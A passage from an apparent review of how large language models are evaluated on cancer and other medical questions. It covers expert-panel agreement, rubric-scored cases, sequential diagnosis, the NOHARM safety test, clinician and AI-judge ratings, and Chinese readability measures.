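| 4 | 60.7% | 25.0% |
| 5 or more | 42.6% | 18.8% |
| All questions | 58.6% | 29.8% |

The models' advantage over guessing was smallest on the two-option questions, where it could have been luck. Without the last column, the models would seem to do well on those questions and badly on the most complicated ones.

How united the experts were mattered more than which model answered. The researchers measured this with a score that also allows for guessing. If the leading option gets a share P of the votes and there are k options, the score is

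100 × (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

A unanimous panel vote scores 100 and an even split scores 0. With four options, a vote in which the leading option gets 55% scores 40. The odds that a model agreed with the panel rose by about 4% with each extra point, or by nearly half with ten extra points. Models agreed with the panel in 75 to 100% of cases when it was almost unanimous and in fewer than half when it was deeply split.

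If the leading option won 45% of the votes, even an expert picked at random from the panel would have only a 45% chance of agreeing with it, and the other 55% of the specialists would not be considered wrong. An agreement rate of 54 to 64% therefore can't be read like an exam mark. It would be more informative next to the rate for a typical panel member.

An oncologist on the research team reviewed the 40 questions on which no more than two of the four models had matched the panel. He judged the models' reasoning worse than the panel's on 18. On the other 22, he either found their choices defensible (14) or thought they had a good point that fit the evidence (8).

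However, the 18 failures were serious. Models recommended immunotherapy after surgery for early triple-negative cancer because it works before surgery, although trials of its use after surgery had failed. In seven cases about hormone-receptor-positive cancer, none of the four models mentioned NATALEE, a major trial of a drug that slows cell division. One model had used the trial correctly in other answers, so it was able to find NATALEE. In two of the eight favorable cases, models recommended hormone-blocking drugs over chemotherapy before surgery for slow-growing, hormone-dependent tumors.

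Only one person made these judgments, and he knew how the panel had voted. He did not review the 41 questions on which at least three models matched the panel. Models are trained on the same trials and guidelines that the experts read, so both can make the same mistake. A later trial may show that the panel's most popular answer was wrong.

### Cases that follow a patient

Clinical cases, like the 10 in the September study, are more like a consultation because the model has to find the relevant details in a patient's record. Experts usually mark the answer against a rubric, a list of what a good answer must include or leave out.

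In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 30 models using unusually detailed lists of this kind. The study covers only nasopharyngeal cancer, which starts behind the nose. The team made 941 cases from the records of 405 patients at two cancer centers. The cases covered six points in care, from first tests to follow-up, and each contained only what doctors knew at that point. The lists had 17,688 criteria, almost 19 per case, all specific to the patient.

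The models did best at diagnosis and worst at staging. On a scale from 0 to 100, their decision-quality scores ranged from 56.8 to 94.7 for diagnosis but from 8.9 to 56.0 for staging. All 30 models scored lower on staging than their own average. GPT-5.1 scored 94.7 for diagnosis, 94.3 for treatment and 54.2 for staging. To stage a cancer, a model has to turn a description of the tumor, the lymph nodes and any distant spread into exact categories, and overlooking one node can change the result.

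A model could identify the relevant facts and still make the wrong decision. When planning the first tests, GPT-5.1 and a small medical model called HealthGPT-Pro-4B were about equally good at picking out the important findings (94.3 and 93.1). But GPT-5.1 scored 96.7 for the decisions it drew from those findings, while HealthGPT-Pro-4B scored 37.3. A knowledge test would probably have missed much of this difference.

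Here too, no model was best at everything. Gemini 3.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had almost the same overall score for decisions, 75.4 and 74.3. Gemini was better at planning tests (88.1 to 75.6) and DeepSeek at choosing treatment (83.7 to 69.4).

Safety failures were also common despite high average scores. The models' average safety scores ranged from 77.5 to 97.1 out of 100, yet the typical model broke at least one safety requirement in 87.7% of the staging cases and 37.6% of the treatment cases. This is partly because a case had about 4.5 safety requirements on average. A model that met each requirement 90% of the time, independently of the others, would still break at least one in about 38% of cases (1 − 0.9⁴·⁵).

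The wording of the request also affected the results. Zhang and colleagues gave the models the same cases with a broad request, a focused one and a detailed checklist. All 30 models made worse decisions with broad requests. Checklists improved the decisions, but the models then made more claims that the record did not support and broke more safety requirements. Patients tend to ask broad questions, so their results may be closer to the lower scores.

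### Finding a diagnosis step by step

Two other studies used clinical cases to test diagnosis, and their results appear to conflict. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, tested 21 models on 29 standardized cases during 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that they revealed each case in stages and that medical students marked the answers against a standard medical manual. Every model named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but failed more than 80% of the time to give an appropriate differential diagnosis, the list of diseases that could explain the symptoms, drawn up before test results are in.

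Arya Rao, who led the study, concluded that the models struggle at the open-ended start of a case. Her colleague Marc Succi called differential diagnosis part of an "art of medicine" that AI cannot currently replicate. The researchers had switched off web search and reasoning, which made the test harder for the models than normal use. However, the training data may have included some of the standardized cases, which would make the 90% figure too high.

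Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, starts with even less information. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that it correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, while physicians who could use textbooks and the internet correctly diagnosed 36%. Without those references, physicians managed 22%, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On a second set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

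*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the research, describes an evaluation in which a doctor or an AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient. Either can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A second LLM has the full case and gives a finding only when asked for it. If the real case didn't include a requested test, this LLM makes up a plausible result, because "not available" would be a clue that the test was irrelevant.

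A third LLM grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct. A 4 allows for a missing detail that would leave treatment largely unchanged. Doctors who checked a sample of these grades mostly agreed with them, and when they disagreed, they usually thought the LLM had been too strict. The team also adds up the price of the tests to discourage a system from ordering everything.

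Microsoft's MAI-DxO has one LLM play five doctors who debate each step. One keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, another looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, and a third argues against expensive tests. This procedure could explain why the system handles open-ended cases that the models in Boston could not. However, Сизов (2026) reports in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that much of the improvement comes from stronger underlying models. The best results came with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

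The system outperformed the physicians by a large margin, but the physicians were general practitioners and general internists who worked alone. Such cases would normally go to specialists or a team, as 박 (2026) points out in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. The simulation also did not test whether patients would fare better. Microsoft plans to study that with a Boston hospital, where real patients will talk to the system and doctors will assess them independently.

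### Advice that could cause severe harm

A correct diagnosis does not guarantee safe advice. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues measured the safety of advice with a test called NOHARM, which they have since updated with models from 2026. It uses 100 cases based on real questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford. The team listed actions a doctor might take in each case, 4,249 in all, and three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9 by how its benefits compared with its harms.

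An error was either a bad action the model recommended or a good one it left out. It counted as severe only if all three physicians gave the action the most extreme rating. By that standard, the 20 LLMs and four medical search tools in the main comparison could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as a missing test or follow-up visit. The medical tools, which look up articles and guidelines before they answer, did best.

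Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than following any model's advice. A chatbot's errors matter differently to someone who can see a specialist tomorrow than to someone who would otherwise get no advice.

The main score balances the two kinds of error. Precision is the share of a model's recommendations that are appropriate, and recall is the share of the appropriate actions that it recommends. They combine into

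F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If ten actions are appropriate and a model recommends five of them and nothing else, its precision is 100%, its recall is 50% and its F1 is 67%. NOHARM also gives severe errors more weight. Nearly all the models had higher precision than recall. Readers cannot easily notice what is missing from a correct but incomplete answer.

The strict marking probably makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. Another LLM marked the answers, and it often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. Its marks matched physicians' marks about as well as physicians' marks matched each other. "Severe harm" means harm that could follow if a doctor treated the answer as a complete plan, and no patient was actually harmed. None of the ten specialties was cancer medicine, so the percentages can't be applied to breast cancer.

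In a related trial, 101 doctors each wrote plans for six of these cases. They did better with access to AI than without it. But even when they could use GPT-5.4, they scored below the leading models working alone, because they often left out good suggestions the chatbot had made. Those who used it exchanged fewer than two messages with it on average.

### Why the scores are so far apart

GPT-5.1 scored 14.6% on the colorectal questions and 94.7 out of 100 for diagnosing nasopharyngeal cancer. The model was the same, so the gap must come from the tests. The colorectal test allowed only a single letter as an answer, while the nasopharyngeal test supplied a patient's record, including the pathology results, and allowed a full answer.

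Differences between model versions explain other gaps. Nori and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on the New England Journal cases with the same basic instructions. GPT-4o identified 49.3% of the diagnoses, and the later model o3 identified 78.6%. A difference that large could reverse a study's conclusion.

People's scores also depend on the information they have. Textbooks and internet access raised the physicians' score on the New England Journal cases from 22% to 36%. The radiologists who answered the 50 breast cancer questions had no such help. Whether a model "beat doctors" depends heavily on conditions like these.

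Finally, the studies measure success differently. A reply that names the right disease but omits a follow-up scan passes a test of diagnosis but fails NOHARM. In the comparison with the St. Gallen panel, a treatment that 40% of specialists chose counts as a miss if another option won 45% of the vote.

Tests of diagnosis are the least relevant to someone with breast cancer, since a pathologist has usually diagnosed the cancer before she starts asking about treatment. Her questions depend more on stage, drugs and follow-up. The models were weak at staging nasopharyngeal cancer, and they may also be weak at staging breast cancer, because doctors stage both by the tumor, the lymph nodes and distant spread. A patient who wants advice from a chatbot would do better to copy the stage from her medical record than to ask the chatbot to work it out from a scan report.

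## Experts' ratings of answers to patients

A question like "Will my children inherit this?" can be answered well in many ways, so researchers can't mark the answers against a key. Instead, they ask clinicians to score each answer on a fixed scale, as the experts in the September 2026 study did. Other teams have used the same method on breast cancer and related subjects, but their studies differ in design, which can change which model scores highest.

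### From a question to a score

Researchers start by collecting questions. *Comparative evaluation of ChatGPT and gemini responses to patient-oriented questions* used 40 questions that surgeons in İzmir, Turkey, took from Google, YouTube and the websites of health institutions. *Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Cancer Survivorship Questions in Hong Kong* drew its questions from cancer charities and online patient groups, and five clinicians then picked the 25 most important.

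The choice of questions can make a test easier. *Comprehensive evaluation of large language models for pediatric pectus excavatum education*, the study of a chest deformity in children, used 30 of 50 candidate questions. It left out very technical questions and any that nobody could answer without a child's examination results. Leaving out the second kind probably raised the scores, because a bad chatbot guesses at the answer instead of asking for the missing facts.

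Next, someone enters each question in a new conversation so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones. The Hong Kong team left web search on, as most patients would. The pectus team turned it off, chose each model's enhanced reasoning mode and limited answers to 300 Chinese characters. Liu and colleagues asked every question twice and penalized varying answers by having the raters score the worse one when the two disagreed.

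The researchers then hide the models' names. In Hong Kong, an assistant removed names and characteristic formatting, put the answers in random order and emailed them to the raters as plain text. The İzmir surgeons received two anonymous booklets at least a week apart. If each booklet held one model's answers, as the description suggests, a surgeon who had become stricter by the second booklet would have marked down only one model. Mixing the models' answers avoids this problem. Liu and colleagues do not mention hiding the names.

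Raters score each answer against written definitions. On the pectus study's six-point scale for accuracy, 6 means no evident errors, 5 means minor flaws and 3 means important errors. The team also used guidelines to list the key points of a good answer in advance, so that all the surgeons looked for the same content.

Some scales combine several qualities in one score. In the Hong Kong study, an answer needed correct facts, any necessary safety warning and advice that fitted the local health system to earn 5 out of 5 for "clinical utility". A correct account of Chinese medicine for fatigue after chemotherapy would lose marks if it did not warn of possible liver damage. Another team using a different scale could agree with every fact in that answer and score it higher.

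Finally, the researchers average the raters' scores for each answer and compare the models, often with the Friedman test. This test ranks the models on each question and checks whether some rank high more often than chance would explain. If they do, the researchers use paired tests to find which models differ.

### How far the raters agree

The usual measure of inter-rater agreement on a scale is the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers:

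ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance from raters and chance)

An ICC of 1 means that all raters gave each answer the same score. At 0, the scores carry no information about which answers are better. Averaging over several raters cancels some of their individual differences. If the ICC for a single rater is r, the ICC for the average of k raters is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

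In the pectus study, the average ratings of six surgeons had ICCs of 0.55 for accuracy, 0.52 for completeness and 0.69 for relevance. These imply ICCs of about 0.17, 0.15 and 0.27 for a single surgeon. Differences between the answers therefore accounted for only about 17% of the variation in one surgeon's accuracy scores. Raising the ICC for average accuracy to 0.8 would require about 20 such surgeons.

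The 13 raters in Chongqing had an ICC of 0.88 for accuracy, which Liu and colleagues call excellent. They do not say whether this is the value for one rater or for the average of all 13. If it is the average, the value for one rater was about 0.36, and the 0.88 is high partly because the panel was large. In Hong Kong, the ICC for clinical utility was only 0.27, with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.47.

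The ICC can be low even when doctors' scores are close. If every surgeon gives every answer a 5 or a 6, the ICC can be near zero because the answers' average scores barely differ. This is likely to happen more often as models improve.

The ranking of models is also more reliable than the score of any single answer, because it averages over all 30 questions and most random disagreement cancels out. Averaging doesn't remove a consistent preference, though. A surgeon who dislikes bullet points will repeatedly mark down a model that uses them.

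For a choice between safe and unsafe, researchers use Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The Hong Kong panel judged safety together, so its members' individual judgments can't be compared. An independent clinician later applied the panel's written rules to all 250 answers in the study and agreed with the panel on 248. About 8% of the answers were unsafe, so two people labeling answers at random at that rate would have agreed on about 85% of them. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.94, close to perfect. Clinicians can apparently agree on whether an answer breaks a written safety rule even when they disagree about how useful it is.

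### What clinicians catch and what they miss

Clinicians notice errors that patients cannot. The pectus paper cites a test of ChatGPT on children's health in which experts found inaccuracies in more than a quarter of the answers, although many parents considered the answers clear and trustworthy. Local clinicians can also spot advice that would be sensible in another country but not in their own. The Hong Kong panel marked some answers unsafe for sending patients to services outside the city or relying on foreign workplace rules.

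Doctors are less suited to judging whether an answer is clear or helpful. A surgeon who has known for decades what a lymph node is can't easily read a sentence as a newly diagnosed patient would. In the small comparison of Chinese chatbots described earlier, doctors rated DeepSeek best, while patients rated Kimi best. The Hong Kong and pectus panels included no patients or relatives, and only the Hong Kong panel had a nurse.

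Long answers may score higher on completeness because they have room for more of the points raters look for. On some forms, though, padding can lower the score. The İzmir form rated answers on avoiding unnecessary detail but not on completeness, so extra length could lose marks and did not directly earn any. The pectus study's character limit reduced the effect of length, but patients who set no limit will often get longer answers.

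Raters may still recognize a model when its name is hidden, because chatbots have habits such as a favorite opening or a closing offer of more help. The pectus team acknowledges that the surgeons may have recognized some of them. Removing the formatting, as in Hong Kong, makes the models harder to recognize but also removes headings and lists that patients would see. Researchers could check for recognition by asking the raters to guess which model wrote each answer. With five models, random guesses would be right 20% of the time.

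### Breast cancer answers in Chinese, 2024 to 2026

Piao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the performance of large language models (LLMs) in answering medical questions*, tested ChatGPT, ERNIE Bot and ChatGLM on 60 breast cancer questions from two oncologists. ChatGPT answered 46 correctly, though six of those answers left out too much. ERNIE Bot and ChatGLM each answered 41 correctly. The differences were not significant. All three did worst on treatment questions, with an average accuracy of 44.4%.

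Answer length made little visible difference to the ratings. ERNIE Bot wrote much shorter answers than ChatGLM but earned almost as many "comprehensive" ratings (34 against 35). The chatbots differed most clearly in tone, and Piao and colleagues found a sense of compassion only in ChatGPT's answers.

In January 2024, Liu and colleagues tested ChatGPT in English, ChatGPT in Chinese and ERNIE Bot on 15 questions from patients and 15 that surgeons had written from guidelines. On the patients' questions, all three had a median accuracy of 5 out of 6, but ChatGPT in English had a higher median for practicality (4 out of 4, against 3 for the others). On the surgeons' questions, ChatGPT in English again had a median accuracy of 5, while the other two fell to 4.

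The differences between ChatGPT's English answers and the other two sets were statistically significant (P < 0.001), but the P value overstates the evidence. Liu and colleagues appear to have treated each of the 13 raters' scores as a separate observation, which gives 195 scores per chatbot from only 15 questions. The postpartum study had the same problem with its repeated answers.

Liu and colleagues also counted every accuracy score of 4 or below as a "hallucination", which gave rates of 19.7% on the patients' questions and 28.9% on the surgeons' questions. But a hallucination usually means invented content, and a 4 on their scale means more correct than incorrect. An answer could score 4 because it was vague or out of date. The share of scores that were a 6, meaning fully correct, is more useful, and it was only 12% on the patients' questions.

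The researchers conclude that ChatGPT in English has the most potential for educating Chinese patients. But the doctors who rated it could read English, and many patients would need a translation to use its answers. Raters also can't be blinded to the language of an answer, so the doctors' expectations about English may have affected the scores.

By 2026, researchers had begun comparing Chinese models. In one test, five models answered 100 common questions about lymphedema, a lasting swelling, usually of the arm, that can follow breast cancer treatment. Three nursing students typed in the questions and five specialists scored the answers. Doubao scored highest for overall quality and accuracy, and tied with Qwen for the highest completeness score. DeepSeek and ERNIE wrote the shortest answers. Agreement among the specialists was moderate (ICC 0.59).

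Doubao did best on almost every measure in the lymphedema study, but it had the lowest accuracy of six chatbots in the kidney study by Yu and colleagues. Both results can be right, because the kidney questions were in English and the chatbot versions may have differed. The lymphedema team used LLMs to help write its questions, so they may be neater than the ones patients type and easier for a model to answer.

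### Forty questions in Turkish

The İzmir surgeons published in PLOS ONE on 16 September 2026, a few days after the report on the five LLMs in simplified Chinese. Four of them scored answers from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on a scale of 1 to 5. GPT-5 had higher medians for accuracy (4.75 vs. 4.25), clarity (4.75 vs. 4.25) and avoiding unnecessary detail (5.00 vs. 4.50). They found no clinically significant misinformation from either model.

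ChatGPT led on every measure, but the surgeons did not all see the same differences between the two models. The table gives the P value for each surgeon's comparison.

| | Accuracy | Clarity | Avoiding unnecessary detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon 1 | 0.52 | 0.84 | < 0.001 |
| Surgeon 2 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Surgeon 3 | 0.003 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| Surgeon 4 | 0.03 | 0.38 | < 0.001 |
| All four, averaged | < 0.001 | 0.005 | < 0.001 |

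Only Surgeon 2's ratings differed significantly between the models on clarity. Without that surgeon, the panel might well have found no significant difference in clarity. The overall result depends less on any one surgeon, because each surgeon's combined scores significantly favored ChatGPT.

All four surgeons gave ChatGPT the full 5 points for avoiding unnecessary detail on all 40 questions. Gemini's answers were longer on 35 of the questions and averaged 244 words, compared with 170 for ChatGPT. When asked whether men can get breast cancer, ChatGPT answered in 138 words and Gemini in 514. A man who has just found a lump might want the longer answer, but the rating form had no score on which the extra detail could earn points. The comparison was also uneven because the Gemini model came from Flash, Google's faster and cheaper line.

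### A different leader for each quality

The pectus excavatum study is the closest match to the September study because it also tested five models in simplified Chinese and used several kinds of rating. The team collected the answers on 6 August 2026 from versions such as Claude Opus 5, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Claude had the highest averages for accuracy and completeness, and DeepSeek had the highest for relevance.

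DeepSeek scored highest for relevance, but the only significant differences were between Qwen, which came last, and each of the other four chatbots. Claude may have been just as relevant as DeepSeek. Claude's lead in accuracy was significant over all four other chatbots, but its lead in completeness was significant only over ChatGPT.

The experts' ratings showed a clearer split. Two experts scored the answers for overall quality and filled in a checklist for patient leaflets, and a third settled disagreements. The checklist covers how easy a text is to understand and whether it includes steps readers can take ("actionability").

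| Average score | ChatGPT | Claude | DeepSeek | Kimi | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (1–5) | 4.23 | 4.80 | 3.80 | 4.00 | 3.10 |
| Understandability (0–11) | 9.90 | 10.00 | 10.07 | 10.10 | 9.47 |
| Actionability (0–3) | 1.47 | 1.87 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 2.57 |

Experts rated Qwen significantly better than every other model on actionability and significantly worse than all of them on the other two measures. They rated Claude significantly higher than the other four models on overall quality. Actionability was the only expert rating on which any model significantly beat Claude.

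That exception depends on three checklist items. Many of the questions did not call for any action, such as what the Haller index is (a measure of how deep the chest deformity is). A model that adds instructions to such an answer gains points without necessarily helping the family. Most readers could reasonably have preferred Claude.

The models' rankings were also more consistent across questions for overall quality than for accuracy. Kendall's W, which can be calculated from the Friedman test, is 1 if the models rank in the same order on every question and close to 0 if the order is random. It was 0.66 for overall quality and about 0.12 for accuracy. Claude was the most accurate on average, but its rank changed a great deal from one question to the next.

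Among similar models, chance alone would usually produce a split result, in which no model leads on every measure. If five models were equally good and the measures were unrelated, the probability that one model led on all m measures would be (1/5)^(m − 1), or one in 625 for five measures. For two models and three measures, as in İzmir, it would be one in four. Real measures overlap, because a rater who likes an answer tends to score it well on everything, so clean wins are more common than these figures suggest, but a split result still needs little explanation.

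The split also appears outside this study. *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis*, which is about bone death in the hip, found that ChatGPT 5.6 Sol gave practical advice with few minor safety omissions in English. In Chinese, its advice was less practical and had more of these omissions. Several other models had few such omissions in either language but gave little practical advice.

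### Unsafe answers in Hong Kong

The Hong Kong study used questions from cancer patients and survivors, in English and traditional Chinese. The panel judged 20 of 200 answers unsafe.

| Model | Unsafe in English, out of 25 | Unsafe in Chinese, out of 25 | Clinical utility in English (1–5) | Clinical utility in Chinese (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 0 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | 5 | 3.91 | 4.07 |
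| HK Chat | 6 | 1 | 3.70 | 4.03 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 4 | 2 | 3.61 | 3.84 |

Gemini had the highest utility in both languages, but DeepSeek was the safest in English. In Chinese, DeepSeek came second for utility but gave the most unsafe answers. A high average utility score can therefore hide unsafe answers, even on a scale that rewards safety warnings.

The kinds of error also differed between English and Chinese. In English, some answers interpreted symptoms or test results too confidently, for example by reassuring a patient about changes in a blood marker for prostate cancer. Others recommended services that the patient could not use. In Chinese, the unsafe answers more often told patients how to manage diabetes or high blood pressure, when to have a vaccination or which supplements to take.

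DeepSeek gave no unsafe answers in English but five in Chinese, while HK Chat, a local chatbot, gave six in English and one in Chinese. The team concludes that safety depends on the language. The pattern is suggestive, but neither difference would be statistically significant in an exact McNemar test. Each model also answered each question only once per language, and its answers might have been different if asked again.

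The team then tried to improve Gemini's answers with a structured prompt, a standard set of instructions sent with every question. The five clinicians wrote it after reviewing the models' mistakes. They instructed Gemini to provide health information without acting as the patient's doctor, make no diagnoses, tell people with urgent symptoms to seek care, and use plain language within a length limit. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, had told the chatbots to answer as a breast cancer specialist.

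With the prompt, Gemini's clinical utility rose from 3.99 to 4.68 in English and from 4.21 to 4.66 in Chinese. All 25 English answers and 21 of the 25 Chinese answers improved. The two unsafe English answers became safe, but a change in only two answers is not statistically significant (P = 0.50).

The improvement in utility is probably real, but its size is doubtful. The same clinicians wrote the prompt, chose the questions and scored the answers. They also designed the prompt to add the warnings and local details that their scale rewarded. The raters were not told which answers came from the prompt, but they may have guessed from the answers' uniform structure. A fair test would use new questions and new raters. The study also doesn't show that the prompt would help DeepSeek, whose Chinese answers had more safety problems.

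### When an AI is the judge

Rating answers takes a lot of expert time. In the pectus study, six surgeons each gave three scores to each of 150 answers, for a total of 2,700 scores. Some researchers therefore have another LLM do the scoring, but the choice of judge can change which chatbot ranks first.

Beijing Friendship Hospital and its partners had both doctors and AI judges score five models' opinions on real cases, according to *首次大模型医学诊断能力测评在京完成* (2026), a report in the newspaper Beijing Daily. The models included GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-Max, and the cases came from seven departments, including oncology. More than 400 doctors scored the opinions without knowing which model had written them. The doctors and the AI judges put different models first, but the newspaper didn't name either model.

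Li Jian, a radiologist on the team, says the AI judges accepted only the standard answer, whereas real cases can have several good ones. With chest pain, for example, a heart specialist thinks first of coronary disease, and a lung specialist of a clot in the lung. This may partly explain why the AI judges and the doctors disagreed. But the doctors also disagreed with each other, and their scores varied with seniority and region. A panel with more junior doctors, or more doctors from another province, might have chosen a different winner.

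AI judges can also be stricter or more lenient than experts, depending on the language. *HealMed* (2026), a set of medical test questions in nine languages, used an LLM to score open-ended answers from 1 to 5. To check the LLM's scores, medical experts scored 45 of the same answers in each of three languages. In the table, a concordance of 1 means identical scores.

| Language | Experts' average | AI judge's average | Scores within one point of each other | Concordance |
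|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.36 | 3.92 | 88.9% | 0.56 |
| Japanese | 4.68 | 3.93 | 64.4% | 0.11 |
| Thai | 3.84 | 3.85 | 95.6% | 0.77 |

The AI judge scored the Chinese answers lower than the experts did on all five qualities. The gap was largest for agreement with the reference answer (3.62 against the experts' 4.24), which fits Li's explanation. For safety, the scores were 4.20 and 4.69. The AI judge rated the answers about equally in all three languages, while the experts rated the Japanese answers much higher than the Thai ones. However, different experts scored each language, and the Thai experts may have been stricter.

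Part of the gap may come from translation. The HealMed team compared machine-translated questions and reference answers with versions that experts had corrected. The AI judge usually gave lower scores with the corrected versions, and the drop was largest in Chinese. The judge may have given higher scores to answers that resembled the literal wording of the machine translation.

Taking 0.44 points off every answer leaves the ranking unchanged, but the ranking can change if the judge is stricter with one model than with another. 45 answers in Chinese are too few to rule out that the judge was. In Hong Kong, Gemini led DeepSeek by 0.08 points for utility in English, so a judge 0.1 points harsher on Gemini than on DeepSeek would have reversed their order.

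Evidence on whether AI judges favor their own answers is mixed. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) found that AI judges generally agreed with specialists on the best model but not on the order of the rest. GPT-5.5 clearly favored its own answers, and the correlation between its rankings and the specialists' (Kendall's tau) was −0.2. With five models, that would mean reversing the specialists' order for six of the ten pairs. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) found no consistent self-preference in three leading judges, though they scored the same answers differently. On one set of cases, the average score GPT-5 gave was 59%, compared with 74% from physicians, while Gemini's average matched the physicians'.

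Combining several AI judges helps only sometimes. In the study of specialists' queries, the correlation for a group of judges was still about zero (−0.07). *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) averaged the scores of three models and compared them with 300 scores from expert panels. Agreement was generally good, but the models were consistently stricter, so the researchers adjusted the models' scores to match the panels'. The three models could compare each answer with a reference diagnosis, which is easier than deciding whether a reply to a worried patient is helpful.

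*AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking an AI judge against physicians separately for each quality it rates. It cites a comparison of five AI judges in which even the best matched clinicians on only some of 11 criteria. For a ranking of chatbots, the check should also cover each chatbot separately, using answers in the language of the test. If the judge's scores differ from the experts' by the same amount for every chatbot, the ranking can still be valid.

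## Measuring how hard Chinese answers are to read

Experts who rate readability often disagree, and they already know the medicine. Software gives the same text the same score every time, so many teams also compute a measure of difficulty. The September study found that its five models differed in linguistic complexity, but what that difference means depends on what the software counts, and tools for Chinese count quite different things.

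### Why English formulas fail in Chinese

Flesch Reading Ease, probably the most widely used English formula, combines the length of sentences with the length of words:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

Higher scores mean easier text. The Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level uses the same two averages with different weights and converts them into an American school grade. Both formulas work because long English words, such as the five-syllable "chemotherapy", tend to be rare and difficult.

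Word length is a weak measure of difficulty in Chinese. Each character is one syllable, so 化疗 (chemotherapy) and 吃饭 (to eat) both have two. *AlphaReadabilityChinese* (Lei, Wei and Liu, 2024) cites a count in which more than 80% of Chinese words had one or two characters.

Chinese writers also put no spaces between words, so software has to decide where each word ends. It could count 乳腺癌 (breast cancer) as one word, or as two, 乳腺 (mammary gland) and 癌 (cancer). These decisions can greatly change the score. If a program divides a sentence of 20 characters into 10 words, the Flesch score is about 27, or "very difficult". If it divides the same sentence into 14 words, the score is about 72, or "fairly easy".

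Some researchers use the English formulas anyway. *Performance evaluation of mainstream large language models in cataract science popularization Q&A* applied seven of these formulas to answers in Mandarin. The researchers acknowledge that the scores may not match the difficulty of Chinese text, but argue that the formulas still allow a fair comparison between models. The comparison is fair only if the formulas measure something that makes Chinese harder to read. Sentence length might be one such feature, but the number of syllables per word mostly reflects how the program divides the text into words.

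An older Chinese formula counts the strokes in each word. *Readability and Content Assessment of Informed Consent Forms* used a version from 1974, in which the comprehension score rises with the share of words that have fewer than ten strokes. Its scores reportedly correlate well with comprehension tests, which is more evidence than some newer tools have. But stroke counts are a poor guide to how hard medical words are to understand. The word 介入 has only six strokes, but in a hospital it usually means treatment through a thin tube in a blood vessel.

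### The difficulty coefficient

For *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis*, the study of bone death in the hip, researchers put 36 patient questions to six models in English and simplified Chinese. They measured the Chinese answers with the Chinese Language Difficulty Coefficient, on which a higher score means harder text. The published results include two components, and for all six models these fit a simple sum:

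coefficient ≈ average sentence length + difficult words per 100 words

The table gives the median for each model's 36 Chinese answers. The last column is a separate software score from the Chinese Readability Platform, where a higher score also means harder text.

| Model | Average sentence length | Difficult words per 100 | Difficulty coefficient | Platform score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 20.79 | 47.75 | 69.28 | 13.16 |
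| Qwen | 22.31 | 52.06 | 74.94 | 13.88 |
| Gemini | 23.34 | 51.61 | 76.53 | 14.09 |
| Claude | 31.63 | 51.09 | 82.40 | 16.77 |
| ChatGPT | 22.86 | 60.35 | 83.88 | 15.86 |
| Doubao | 57.46 | 54.62 | 111.86 | 13.94 |

Doubao's component medians add up to 112.08 and DeepSeek's to 68.54. Both totals differ from the published coefficients because the medians of two components don't always add up to the median of their sum. The largest difference for any model is 1.6 points.

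Doubao's coefficient is about 43 points higher than DeepSeek's, and sentence length accounts for about 37 of them. If Doubao's sentences had been as short as DeepSeek's, its coefficient would have been about 75, close to Qwen's and lower than ChatGPT's or Claude's.

Similar coefficients can also have different causes. ChatGPT used difficult words more often than Claude, while Claude wrote longer sentences. An editor would need to replace or explain terms in ChatGPT's answers and split sentences in Claude's. The sum treats one extra unit of sentence length as equal to one additional difficult word in every 100, but the study offers no evidence that readers find the two equally hard.

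No model met the researchers' target of 30 or below, and a typical answer could not have met it. Difficult words alone contributed at least 48 points, so even an answer written in one-word sentences would have scored too high. The software counted about half of all words as difficult, a share that depends on how its designers defined difficulty. *Predicting the Linguistic Accessibility of Chinese Health Translations* points out that readability tools lack a clear, consistent definition of easy and hard words. The hip study gives no evidence that patients understand an answer better when its coefficient is below 30.

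### When a list counts as one sentence

Doubao's sentences were on average nearly twice as long as Claude's, which were the next longest. Formatting could explain part of this difference. Programs often use a period, question mark or exclamation mark to find the end of a sentence, but items in a Chinese list may end with a semicolon or no punctuation.

Suppose an answer is a list of six ten-word items, with a period only after the last. The average sentence length is 10 words if a program treats line breaks as sentence endings, but 60 if it counts only periods, which adds 50 points to the coefficient. Most readers would probably find the list easier to read than a paragraph with the same words.

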